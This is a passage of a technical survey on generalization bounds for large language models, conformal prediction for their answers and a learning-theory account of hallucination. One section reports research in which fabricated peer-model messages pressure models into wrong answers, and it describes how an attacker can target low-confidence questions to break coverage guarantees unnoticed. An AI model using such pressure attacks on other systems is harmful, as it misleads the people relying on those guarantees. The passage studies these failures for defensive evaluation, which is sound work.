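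Lotfi and colleagues answer the objection that web documents copy one another by arguing that independence depends on how one samples, so random draws from a collection of near-identical texts are still independent. This is correct, but if the draws come from a fixed collection, the bound applies only to that collection and not to text written later.

### Tokens as examples

Obtaining the bounds in this first work degraded the models so much that they produced ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used more examples, rather than smaller model files, by counting tokens instead of documents. OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as it has documents. Tokens depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them, but a related inequality for martingales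 does.

A martingale is a running total whose next change averages zero whatever has happened before. The winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games are an example, even if she sets each stake after looking at her earlier results. For text, consider the loss a model should expect at position $i$, given all the tokens before it, and subtract the loss it actually suffers there. Given those earlier tokens, the difference averages zero, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality then keeps the total small in the same way as Hoeffding's does for independent terms. After a union bound over descriptions, with $m$ tokens and probability at least $1-\delta$:

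$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \le -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With so many examples, ordinary compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters rounded to between 2 and 4 bits each, and computed bounds on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. As a rough calculation, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 17.5 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, which makes the square root about 0.20. With LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the range is 18.1 bits. Multiplying the two gives a penalty of about 3.6 bits per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty is about 1.2 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token, so both penalties are small enough to allow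 a non-vacuous bound on models that write fluent text.

The left-hand side of this inequality, however, averages over the contexts in the data and redraws only the next token in each, so it is not the population risk. A model could do well on it by memorizing the continuation of every context in which only one continuation is likely, such as the middle of a famous quotation. Lotfi and colleagues respond that the next token is quite uncertain in most contexts, and they measured this uncertainty with LLaMA2-7B. They also estimated the left-hand side for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is weak evidence because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes and larger models tend to do better at everything.

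The 70-billion-parameter model has a larger penalty than the 7-billion one in this calculation, because its file is ten times longer and the number of tokens is the same. In practice, developers train larger models on more data. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, imply that parameters and tokens should increase in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, the square root is then about 0.26 for a model of any size. Azuma's inequality therefore gives no reason to expect larger models to generalize better.

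Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace it with an inequality that also accounts for the variance of the loss. A good model rarely assigns a very low probability to the correct token, so its losses vary much less than their full range allows. In the resulting bound, the gap depends on the number of parameters per token, the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the parameters to a fixed number of bits. Along the Chinchilla path, the number of parameters per token stays constant while the variance and rounding error fall as models grow, so the bound improves with scale. Finzi and colleagues explain the smaller rounding error by arguing that a model's capacity grows faster than the rate at which it can absorb new information, which leaves larger models with more spare capacity.

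### Reinforcement learning and prompts

Bounds on pretraining loss do not cover post-training. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA because training for dialogue had made those models worse at predicting ordinary text. A bound for post-training should instead concern the quality of answers.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a non-vacuous bound for tasks in which a program can check the answer, for example by running a piece of code on tests. They treat each prompt as an example, so the tokens within an answer need not be independent. The answers are still random, because a language model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the parameters. They separate this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random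 number from a fixed distribution to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Once the random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the parameters determine the answer, and the union bound works as before.

Only the change to the parameters needs describing, because the decoder can contain the base model, here Qwen3.5-4B with 4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA update. They then trained a "student" to imitate it using only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. Finally they rounded each number to one of five values. With $m$ training prompts, they estimated accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen ones. The table shows how many percentage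 points the bound subtracts from the student's measured accuracy when one puts these numbers into their formula with $\delta = 0.05$:

| Task | Training prompts | Size of the update in bits | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

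The certified accuracy exceeds the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points. An update of 7,726 bits contains about one sixtieth of a bit per mathematics problem, so it cannot have improved the score by storing the answers.

The proof requires a decoder chosen without knowledge of the training prompts, but the base model could have stored some of them. The general-knowledge set includes MMLU and ARC, public tests that have been online for years. If Qwen's pretraining data contained these questions, the decoder depends on the sample and the guarantee no longer follows. Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their limitations.

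In prompt optimization, a developer keeps a model's parameters fixed and searches for an instruction that makes it do well on some labeled examples. The hypothesis class is the set of possible instructions. Akinwande and others proposed in 2023 using a language model as the prior, so that the penalty for a prompt is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its text. Short, natural instructions get small penalties. With plenty of data, the resulting bounds came within a few points of the true error.

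In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried this with at most 160 examples on a yes-or-no task, detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They made the prior more informative by first giving the language model a sentence about the task. Minimizing the bound produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. Minimizing training error produced a long instruction listing race, religion and other characteristics, which had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%) and a vacuous bound. One small dataset cannot show that shorter prompts generalize better, and a bound of 46.8% is only slightly better than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

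### The compressed model and the deployed one

A compression bound covers the model that the decoder rebuilds. Nagarajan and Kolter used a linear classifier to show that a bound for a simplified model need not carry over to the original, and for language models the two can differ greatly. The first bounds covered models that could barely produce coherent text. Zhu and colleagues' student models keep between 84% and 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA training, and the bound doesn't cover the better teacher models. This limitation matters less for LLaMA, since people do run the rounded versions. But Lotfi and colleagues found that as they compressed a model further, it lost memorized facts sooner than regular patterns, so a bound for the compressed model may be least informative about factual recall.

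One answer is to deploy the compressed model. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for companies that adapt a model to a single task and want a guarantee before using it.

Bazinet and colleagues offer another. Suppose $f$ is the deployed classifier and $h$ is a compressed surrogate with a good bound. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so:

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr\big(f(x) \ne h(x)\big)$$

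The disagreement can be estimated on fresh unlabeled inputs, which are easy to obtain. On MNIST, this method certified an error of at most 3.45% for an unmodified network with a test error of 0.50%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.06% and the test error was 5.84%.

Much of the looseness on CIFAR-10 comes from counting the same mistakes twice. Wherever the surrogate was wrong and the deployed network was right, the mistake counted as both a surrogate error and a disagreement between the two. The surrogate's test error was 14.95%, and the disagreement must be at least the difference between the two error rates, about 9.1 points, so the sum of the surrogate's error and the disagreement could not fall below 24% even with unlimited data. A better surrogate would help, but compression contributed little in these experiments. Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on half of the training data,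 then added a compressed update of about 30 bytes, which they report improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all. Their tightest certificate, 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, with no compression penalty.

The same method can compare a model with its rounded version when both are too large for a useful bound. For classifiers of product reviews based on GPT-2 and DistilBERT, Bazinet and colleagues certified that rounding to 4 bits changed the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. For the log loss of a language model, the method needs labeled held-out data, which a developer could use to test the deployed model directly.

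Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to avoid the objection altogether. They divide the space of images into 200 cells and count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 public ImageNet networks as released. For a network with 645 million parameters and a test error of 11.8%, the bound is 42.2% when the cells are placed at random.

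Their added term doesn't depend on the network. With randomly placed cells, it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ImageNet labels to a training error of 4.8%, so the formula would cap its error on new images at about 41.5%. Its true error is 99.9%. The theorem assumes only i.i.d. examples and a bounded loss, and randomly labeled images meet both conditions, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The mistake appears to be in a step of the proof that holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training examples as independent draws. That is valid for a network chosen in advance, but a trained network was fitted to those examples. The approach also gives weak bounds on smaller datasets. Bazinet and colleagues obtained error bounds of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of guessing.

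Held-out data remain the simplest way to certify an unmodified model. If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 prompts and graded one answer to each, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a guarantee 1.9 points below the measured score, instead of 6 to 11, and it would have covered the teacher as well as the student. The practical advantage of a compression bound is that every labeled example can be used for training. Its main interest is scientific, because it gives a reason why performance on the training data carries over to new data, while a held-out test only confirms that it does.

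### Wrong answers and unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a language model invents a court case, and its developer has a token-level bound on the model's average loss over a trillion predictions. If one token in 10,000 is the crucial part of a citation, and the model's loss on each of these is 10 bits higher because it favors a false one, the average rises by 0.001 bits. The penalty in the LLaMA calculation was more than a thousand times larger than that, so a model could get nearly every citation wrong without noticeably changing its bound.

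Bounds on the accuracy of whole answers are more useful here because they count each wrong answer in full. They can rule out overfitting as the main cause of a drop in accuracy, though they don't identify the cause of any particular error. If the mathematics student scores 30 points lower on customers' problems than on its training problems, overfitting to the sample accounts for at most 10.9 points of the drop, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5% or the base model had seen the problems before. Most of the drop must then come from a difference between the customers' problems and the training problems. A bound can therefore help trace a failure to a violated assumption, although a held-out test would do the same with a smaller margin of error.

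None of these bounds holds for prompts outside the training distribution. The token-level bound is the narrowest, since it doesn't even cover new contexts from the same source. Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers new prompts from the same distribution, and they extend it to other distributions only by collecting labeled prompts there. The description length then drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test on held-out data. When they tested each of the four students on the other three tasks this way, the certified accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy in nine of the twelve cases. The student trained on database queries did worst, with a certified accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's. This could not be predicted from its small description, because description length measures how much the update could have memorized, not which tasks it helps or harms.

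## Conformal prediction for language model answers

A held-out test measures how often a finished model is wrong. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of data to reach an error rate that the developer chooses in advance. The system returns a set of answers instead of one, and the method makes the sets just large enough that, for an error rate of 10%, 90% of them contain the correct answer. Like a held-out test, it doesn't use the network's parameters or details of its training.

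### Setting the threshold

All the results below use split conformal prediction, which needs a trained model and a *calibration set* of $n$ labeled examples that the model was not trained on. It also needs a *nonconformity score*, a number that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. For multiple-choice questions, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer.

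Suppose a developer has $n = 999$ questions with known answers and accepts a miss rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. She runs the model on every question and records the score of the correct answer, which is one minus the probability the model assigns to it. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, which here is the 900th. If that score is 0.85, the system answers a new question with every option that has a probability of at least 15%. This set may hold one option if the model puts most of its probability on a single answer, or three or four if the probability is more spread out.

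The proof that these sets cover the correct answer 90% of the time is short, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives it in a few lines. Add the score of the new question's correct answer, which nobody knows yet, to the 999 calibration scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted order. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th calibration score, and this happens exactly when it takes one of the first 900 places. If there are no ties:

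$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$, so coverage with 999 examples lies between 90% and 90.1%. Very small calibration sets give useless results. With eight examples, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats the threshold as infinite in such cases, so the system returns every possible answer.

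The proof works for any model and any score. Even if the scores were random numbers, the sets would contain the correct answer 90% of the time, because they would include about 90% of all options. A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage.

The 1,000 examples must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. I.i.d. examples meet this condition, but independence isn't required. If the developer draws 1,000 questions at random without replacement from a bank of 5,000, each draw affects the next, yet every order is still equally likely. Exchangeability fails when the distribution of examples depends on their position in the sequence, for instance when she calibrates on January's questions and uses the system in June, after people have started asking about other things.

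The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. Once the developer has fixed a threshold, its true coverage may be 89% or 91%. With 999 scores and no ties, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 0.9 percentage points. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), coverage for a given calibration set concentrates at or above the target as the set grows.

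### From multiple choice to free text

A chatbot has so many possible answers that the set of all texts passing a threshold would be far too large to show anyone. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses a single text to represent a set. The *entailment set* of a text contains every statement from which the text follows. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", and also from the same sentence with any other Kentucky town. A text is correct exactly when the true answer is in its entailment set, so a guarantee of coverage is also a guarantee of correctness. A less specific text has a larger entailment set, so the system enlarges the set by deleting claims from the text.

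In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then split it into separate claims. To score a claim's reliability, they generated five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many supported it. They also marked by hand which claims were true. Claims scoring below a cutoff are removed, and the nonconformity score of the whole answer is the lowest cutoff at which all remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer has four claims with reliability scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the one scoring 3 is false. The cutoff must be just above 3, which also removes the true claim scoring 1.

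The rest follows the multiple-choice procedure. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the calibration answers' cutoffs. The system deletes a new answer's claims that score below this threshold, and GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into prose. The remaining claims are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each answer counts as one example, so this guarantee holds however the claims within an answer depend on one another.

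Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On FActScore, which asks for short biographies, about 25% of GPT-4's answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and MATH, a set of competition problems, about 75% of the answers were fully correct before filtering. Filtering raised this by about 15 percentage points on each dataset and removed a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH.

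Filtering removed the birth date and an award nomination from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. In a problem that asked for $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, GPT-4 had wrongly evaluated the middle term as $i$. The filtered answer kept the two correct evaluations and left the middle term unevaluated. But each threshold in the main test came from only 25 answers, and the share of correct answers varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

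An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined this problem in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), using systems that give the model a reference text along with the question. When they set a high target for correctness, many filtered answers were empty or contained too little to be useful, even though the reference had the information the model needed. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between correctness and usefulness in systems that search several times before answering. How much of an answer remains after filtering depends mainly on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models were not reliably better at separating them, and that a small model trained to judge whether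 one text supports another did as well or better with a fraction of the computation.

The filter also judges each claim separately, so in a chain of reasoning it may keep a correct step but delete one that it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a fix called coherent factuality, which requires the answer to include the steps that support each surviving step. This fix needs a correct map of which steps depend on which, and such a map may not exist in practice. The guarantee also assumes that joining the surviving claims into prose adds no new ones, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model doing the rewriting can introduce false claims. That paper proposes calibrating the distribution from which the model draws its answers, which avoids having to remove claims from a finished text.

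### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

All of these are guarantees of *marginal coverage*, an average over the cases the system meets. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Similarly, a chatbot whose prompts are 90% about famous people and 10% about obscure ones could reach 90% coverage while failing on every prompt about an obscure person.

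*Conditional coverage* would require 90% coverage for each individual input. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data because, as with distribution shift, examples give no information about inputs they don't include. If a multiple-choice question is so rare that it almost certainly isn't in the calibration set, any of its four options could be correct. To reach 90% coverage whichever option is correct, the system must include each one at least about 90% of the time, so it has to return nearly all of them. For numerical predictions from continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues cite a theorem that the ranges must have infinite expected length at almost every input.

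Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method meets it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the patients, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. They proved that if the subgroups can be arbitrary, no method does substantially better than this kind of solution, which produces very wide ranges.

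A developer can avoid this problem by naming the groups in advance. She can calibrate separately for medical and legal prompts, for example, if she has enough labeled examples of each. Barber and colleagues give a method for larger families of groups, such as all groups of patients with similar characteristics, and show that the width of the ranges depends on the family's VC dimension. For free text, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and others that extends Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to provide guarantees across subgroups of prompts.

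### Changes after calibration

Conformal prediction does not guarantee conditional coverage. Marginal coverage can also fail if the examples stop being exchangeable, which can happen with language models even when the questions stay the same.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then gave the models the same kind of questions with a fabricated conversation in which other language models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the other models in the conversation disagreed or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

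The threshold was permissive enough to keep any option to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.04%, so the peers must have pushed the correct answer below that level on many questions. In one run, 19.8% of questions lost coverage under pressure and 3.2% gained it, for a net loss of 16.6 points. Sharing one threshold among the four models was part of the problem, but giving each model its own did not solve it. Coverage was then 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, while Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%.

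Coverage also fell much further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of the questions on which it was unsure but still just inside the threshold. Coverage on these questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%. The impossibility of conditional coverage doesn't explain this drop, because coverage on them was close to the target before the peers appeared. An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the correct answers. When Hu and Su put pressure only on the 10% of questions with the least confident predictions, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

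These failures matter when a system uses the set's size to decide whether to act. Under one published rule, the system acts alone if the set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a person. On questions where pressure changed the combined predictor's top choice from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71.4%.

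Routine engineering changes can do similar damage. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters under twelve configurations. These combined three levels of numerical precision with four *temperatures*, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more extreme when it is low and more even when it is high. They fixed the system in use at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, then compared thresholds from each configuration. The table gives average coverage over the eight models, with a target of 90%:

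| Dataset | Calibrated on the same configuration | Average over the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A change in temperature can cause this. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and the calibrated system includes every option with a probability above 25% in its prediction set. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them. This gives about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the second option drops out of the set. The order of the options hasn't changed, so testing the accuracy of the model's top choice would not reveal the problem.

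On a fourth dataset, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, and on the other datasets some mismatches raised coverage above it. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision are each enough to cause failures. Their summary figures do not separate the two effects, because the averages for a fixed deployed temperature or precision still include calibration configurations that differ in both.

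Free-text filters have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues took a threshold calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of correct answers fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

### Repairs and what they require

If only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can give more weight to calibration questions that have become more common. Let $r(x)$ be the frequency of question $x$ in use divided by its frequency in calibration. In *weighted conformal prediction*, the threshold for a new question $x$ is the smallest $q$ that satisfies:

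$$\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} r(x_i) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\left(\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i) + r(x)\right)$$

When all the ratios are 1, this is the same as the ordinary rule. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are about history and 20% are about law, but in use 20% are about history and 80% are about law. The ratios are then 0.25 for history and 4 for law, so each law question counts sixteen times as much as a history question. The method restores the full guarantee if the developer knows the ratios and the relation between a question and the score of its correct answer has not changed.

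Nobody knows the ratios for prompts in ordinary language, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate them from a batch of unlabeled prompts from the new domain. An embedding model turns each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. Prompts that the classifier scores as typical of the new domain get high weights. If the new question has a much larger ratio than all the calibration questions, the formula gives an infinite threshold, so Lin and colleagues replace $r(x)$ with the largest weight in the calibration set.

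They tested the method on 16 open models, calibrating on one exam subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary calibration, every model fell well short of 90% coverage on some pairs, and several fell well short on more than half. The new weights raised every model's median coverage, with the largest gains where the shortfall had been worst, and made the sets modestly larger. The guarantee is weaker than 90% because it subtracts a term for the remaining difference between the two domains' score distributions. A developer cannot calculate that term without labeled answers from the new domain.

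Reweighting questions does not correct for peer pressure or a change in temperature. Neither changes how often each question appears, so every ratio is 1. One could treat the peers' messages as part of the question, but Hu and Su object that an attacker can change the messages after seeing any estimate, so there is no fixed distribution to compare with.

Calibrating again under the new condition does work. When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under pressure, coverage returned to 90.0%, and on the vulnerable tenth of questions it rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Under the rule about when to ask a person, the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and used without pressure. The developer must also know which questions an attacker will target, and a developer who knew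 that could remove the false messages instead.

A developer who knows how the configuration might change, but not which change will occur, can calibrate a threshold for each possible configuration and use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives the promised coverage under all of those configurations, provided the developer has labeled examples for each. They also tried inferring the current configuration from the model's output and using the largest threshold among the plausible ones. This can produce even larger sets, because part of the permitted error has to cover wrong inferences.

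The guarantee still fails if calibration underestimates the change. In Chen and colleagues' test answers, a quarter of the claims were planted falsehoods. Calibrating on answers in which a tenth of the claims were planted falsehoods was not enough to meet the target. Raising that share to a quarter met the target, but far more answers were left empty.

### Finding the cause of a drop in coverage

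Detecting a drop in coverage requires labeled answers from actual use. In 100 such answers, a system with 90% coverage should miss about 10, give or take 3, so a fall to 74%, or about 26 misses, is easy to see. The targeted attack lowered overall coverage only to 86%, and reliably distinguishing that drop from chance would take about 500 labeled answers.

Peer pressure, a lower temperature and an unfamiliar subject could all produce the same 74% coverage. To narrow down the cause, the developer can rerun her calibration questions, which have known answers, through the system as people now use it. If coverage on these questions has also fallen, something about the system or its surroundings has changed, and she can restore the old settings one at a time until coverage recovers. If it is still 90%, she should suspect the new questions, and can check whether coverage recovers when she calibrates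 on questions of the same kind. Either result would trace the failure to a violated assumption and provide the evidence for it. However, the test can miss peer pressure unless she reproduces the messages the model received in use.

This procedure finds the condition that matters but not the mechanism inside the network. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B were about equally confident when they answered alone. Under pressure, the probability of the correct answer fell by 15 percentage points on average for Gemma and by 75 for Qwen. The coverage figures do not explain the difference. Hu and Su could roughly rank models by vulnerability with a stress test that counts how often peers change a model's answer, though each comparison included only six models. Doula and Mühlhäuser likewise say they have no theory to predict which configuration changes will cause failures.

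A single wrong answer can occur even when no assumption is violated. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a system that works exactly as intended still fails in about one case in ten. If a filtered answer cites an invented court case, the most likely reason is that the model repeated the invention when it answered the same prompt again, which gave the claim a high reliability score. Explaining why a model would repeat a falsehood so consistently requires examining how it was trained.

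## Hallucination as classification error

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, opens with this example and uses classical learning theory to explain such errors. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a model that imitates text well must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true. This result is a lower bound on how often a model is wrong, unlike the upper bounds in the preceding sections.

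### From writing to judging

The derivation compares generating true statements with recognizing them. Let $V$ be the set of valid strings and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Training text comes from a distribution $p$ over $V$. The model is another distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(E)$ is the probability that it generates a string in $E$.

Kalai and colleagues then define a yes-or-no task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A coin toss decides whether the test string is a valid one drawn from $p$ or a false one drawn uniformly from $E$, and a classifier has to say which. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a string if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, so that a string counts as valid when the model gives it more probability than a uniform choice among the false strings would. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be this classifier's error rate and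 $A$ the set of strings it accepts. Then:

$$\mathrm{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

A model that has never seen a person's birthday has 365 possible statements to choose from, of which one is valid. If it spreads its probability evenly, each statement gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 1/2$. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is $364/365$, both of which round to 99.73%.

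The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false string makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the classifier accepts it, the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its share of the test. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

For rejected valid strings, let $B$ be the set of all strings at or below the threshold. Half of the test consists of valid strings, so the rejected ones add $p(B)/2$ to the classifier's error rate. The model generates strings from $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta$. The valid strings in $B$ account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The model therefore generates false strings from $B$ with probability at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$. Adding the two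 parts gives the bound.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that answer prompts. It replaces $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false answers to any prompt. For birthdays, where "I don't know" is also a valid answer, this ratio is 2/364. Neither proof depends on the network's architecture or on it producing one word at a time.

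### Why pretraining keeps the miscalibration small

A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only recites sentences from its training data. These models don't contradict the theorem, because $\delta$ is large for both. If the reciting model's training data covers 80% of what people write, weighted by how often they write it, then all of the model's output is above the threshold but only 80% of real text is, so $\delta = 0.2$.

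$\delta$ is a crude measure of calibration. A weather forecaster passes a comparable test if, over all the days when she gives at least some fixed chance of rain, her average forecast matches the fraction of those days when it rained. An auditor can estimate $\delta$ by comparing the share of sampled real text that scores above the threshold with the share of sampled model text that does.

Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. Suppose a developer could multiply the probabilities of all accepted strings by a factor $s$ and then rescale everything to sum to 1. The cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over real text, would change by $-p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat p(A) + \hat p(B)\big)$. At $s = 1$, its slope is:

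$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\Big|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

The size of this slope is $\delta$. If accepted strings make up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of real text, lowering $s$ a little lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has $\delta = 0$, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

The loss in this argument is the population risk, but training lowers the training risk. A network that memorized its training sample perfectly would have a very low training loss and a large $\delta$, so the argument also assumes that the model does not overfit much. Direct evidence for calibration is limited. Kalai and colleagues reprint histograms from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match how often it is right. Those questions have four options, so the histograms don't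 measure $\delta$ for free text.

### Facts without a pattern

The reduction gives a useful lower bound only if the Is-It-Valid task is hard. It is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next one. In classical terms, the VC dimension is very high. In the formal model, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all other prompts. The training text contains that answer with some probability and "I don't know" otherwise.

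If the answer to a prompt never appears in the training data, the trained model is independent of that answer, so we can treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. The model's classifier then has an expected error rate of one half on that prompt, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the 365 dates. The *missing mass*, which is the probability that a new example from the distribution states a fact that the training data doesn't contain, is therefore a rough lower bound on twice $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

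Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, following Alan Turing, estimates it from the number of facts that appear exactly once. A fact that makes up a fraction $q$ of all statements is absent from $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-q)^N$. It appears exactly once with probability $Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$. Summing over all facts gives:

$$\mathbb E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum q(1-q)^N, \qquad \mathbb E\left[\frac{\text{facts seen once}}{N}\right] = \sum q(1-q)^{N-1}$$

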